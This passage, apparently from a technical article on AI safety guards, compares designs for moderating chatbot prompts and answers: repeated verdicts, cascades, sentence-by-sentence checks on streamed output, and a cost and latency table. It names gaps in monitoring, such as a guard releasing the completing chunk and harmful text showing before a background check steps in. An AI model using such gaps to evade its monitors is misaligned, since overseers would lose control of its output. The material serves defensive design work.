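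Reading the label probability once also shows which texts are unclear. When Na's single-pass guard abstained on the half of the cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator could request more verdicts only for the unclear texts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) simulated this for a judge model that picks the best of four answers to each of 500 prompts. Scoring every answer five times raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 23% of the extra queries. The operator could also send unclear texts to whichever model is cheapest for the likely answer, as in the two-specialist policy of Li and colleagues.

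### Holding back an answer while verdicts accumulate

The delay matters most when the filter checks the chatbot's answer. A check on the prompt can run while the main model starts work, so the user may not notice the time taken by a few extra verdicts, but a check on the answer has to finish before the user sees the text. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out that a monitor can correctly identify a forbidden passage and still fail if it releases the chunk that completes it.

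The simplest approach is to hold the whole answer. At 40 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes four seconds to write, and the user sees nothing until it is complete and the guard has decided. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, instead hold back one sentence at a time. Their guard checks each sentence while the main model writes the next. They estimated the added delay for a typical answer of 16 short chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check:

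- One check after the full answer adds 36 milliseconds.
- Pausing the main model for a check after every chunk adds 576 milliseconds.
- Checking each chunk while the next one is being written adds 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, and about 100 at 320.

The third method leaves some room for resampling. At 40 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write, which is enough time for six of these checks in a row. At 160 tokens a second there is time for only one, so further checks would have to run in parallel. If a reasoning guard that needs a second per verdict checked every chunk, the text would fall further and further behind at either speed unless several checks ran at once. It would also freeze mid-answer wherever the verdicts disagreed. OpenAI avoids the wait in some cases by running Safety Reasoner in the background while the user reads and intervening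 if it finds a problem, though the user may already have seen some of the harmful text.

Checking an answer as it is generated catches most harmful answers early. Na's guard interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way in, but its threshold favoured early stopping and it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Yu and colleagues' guard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. Both false-alarm rates are far above a 1% target. To meet such a target, the operator has to set the threshold for the whole answer, as the calibrated monitors described earlier do.

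### A budget for one million requests

The following budget compares the designs on the same traffic. Of one million requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the guard flags each with probability 0.8. A tenth of the harmless requests are contested, and the guard flags each of those with probability 0.1. It never flags the rest.

AI Viewer's *OpenAI* listing, last updated in April 2026, gives a price of $0.075 per million input tokens for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. If output tokens cost $0.30 per million, and each call uses 1,000 input tokens for the policy and text and 250 output tokens for reasoning, a verdict costs $0.00015, or $150 per million verdicts. For latency, the assumption is that 19 calls in 20 take one second and the rest take three. The parallel designs act as soon as the missing verdicts can't change the result.

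The two cascades first run a single-pass guard on every request. Each pass takes 0.07 seconds and costs half as much as a reasoning verdict. The single-pass guard clears the uncontested requests and mistakenly clears 2% of the harmful ones. The reasoning guard then samples repeated verdicts for the rest.

| Design | Reasoning verdicts | Cost | Average delay | 99th percentile | False blocks | Misses |
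|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1.00 million | $150 | 1.1 s | 3 s | 9,990 | 200 |
| Seven at once | 7.00 million | $1,050 | 1.0 s | 1 s | 270 | 33 |
| Four, then three | 4.02 million | $602 | 1.0 s | 3 s | 510 | 43 |
| SPRT, cap of eight | 2.07 million | $311 | 2.3 s | 6 s | 620 | 47 |
| Cascade, then SPRT | 0.27 million | $116 | 0.4 s | 5.1 s | 620 | 66 |
| Cascade, then seven at once | 0.71 million | $181 | 0.2 s | 1.1 s | 270 | 53 |

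Without a cascade, the SPRT saves $739 compared with the fixed vote. Once a cheap first stage has removed the clear texts, it saves only $65, and the slowest 1% of requests take at least five seconds instead of about one. At these prices, an operator with a cascade should spend the extra $65 on the fixed vote and draw its verdicts in parallel. The SPRT makes more sense when nobody is waiting for the result, such as when scanning stored conversations, or when the guard is much more expensive. Reusing the processed input would narrow the gap further by reducing the cost of the fixed vote without a cascade from $1,050 to $600.

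Mistakes cost more than verdicts in every row but one. With the earlier losses of $1 per false block and $20 per miss, the total cost is about $1,510 for the cascade with seven parallel verdicts, between $1,880 and $2,060 for the other designs that resample, and about $14,100 for the design that uses a single verdict. However, if the cascade's first stage cleared 4% of harmful requests instead of 2%, the SPRT without a cascade would be slightly cheaper.

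The table's figures also hold only if all contested texts have the same flag probability. If the probabilities vary as in the earlier beta-distribution example, seven verdicts produce about 6,400 false blocks instead of 270, and 150 misses instead of 33. The operator would pay $900 more than for a single verdict and still have nearly two thirds of the false blocks that a single verdict produces.
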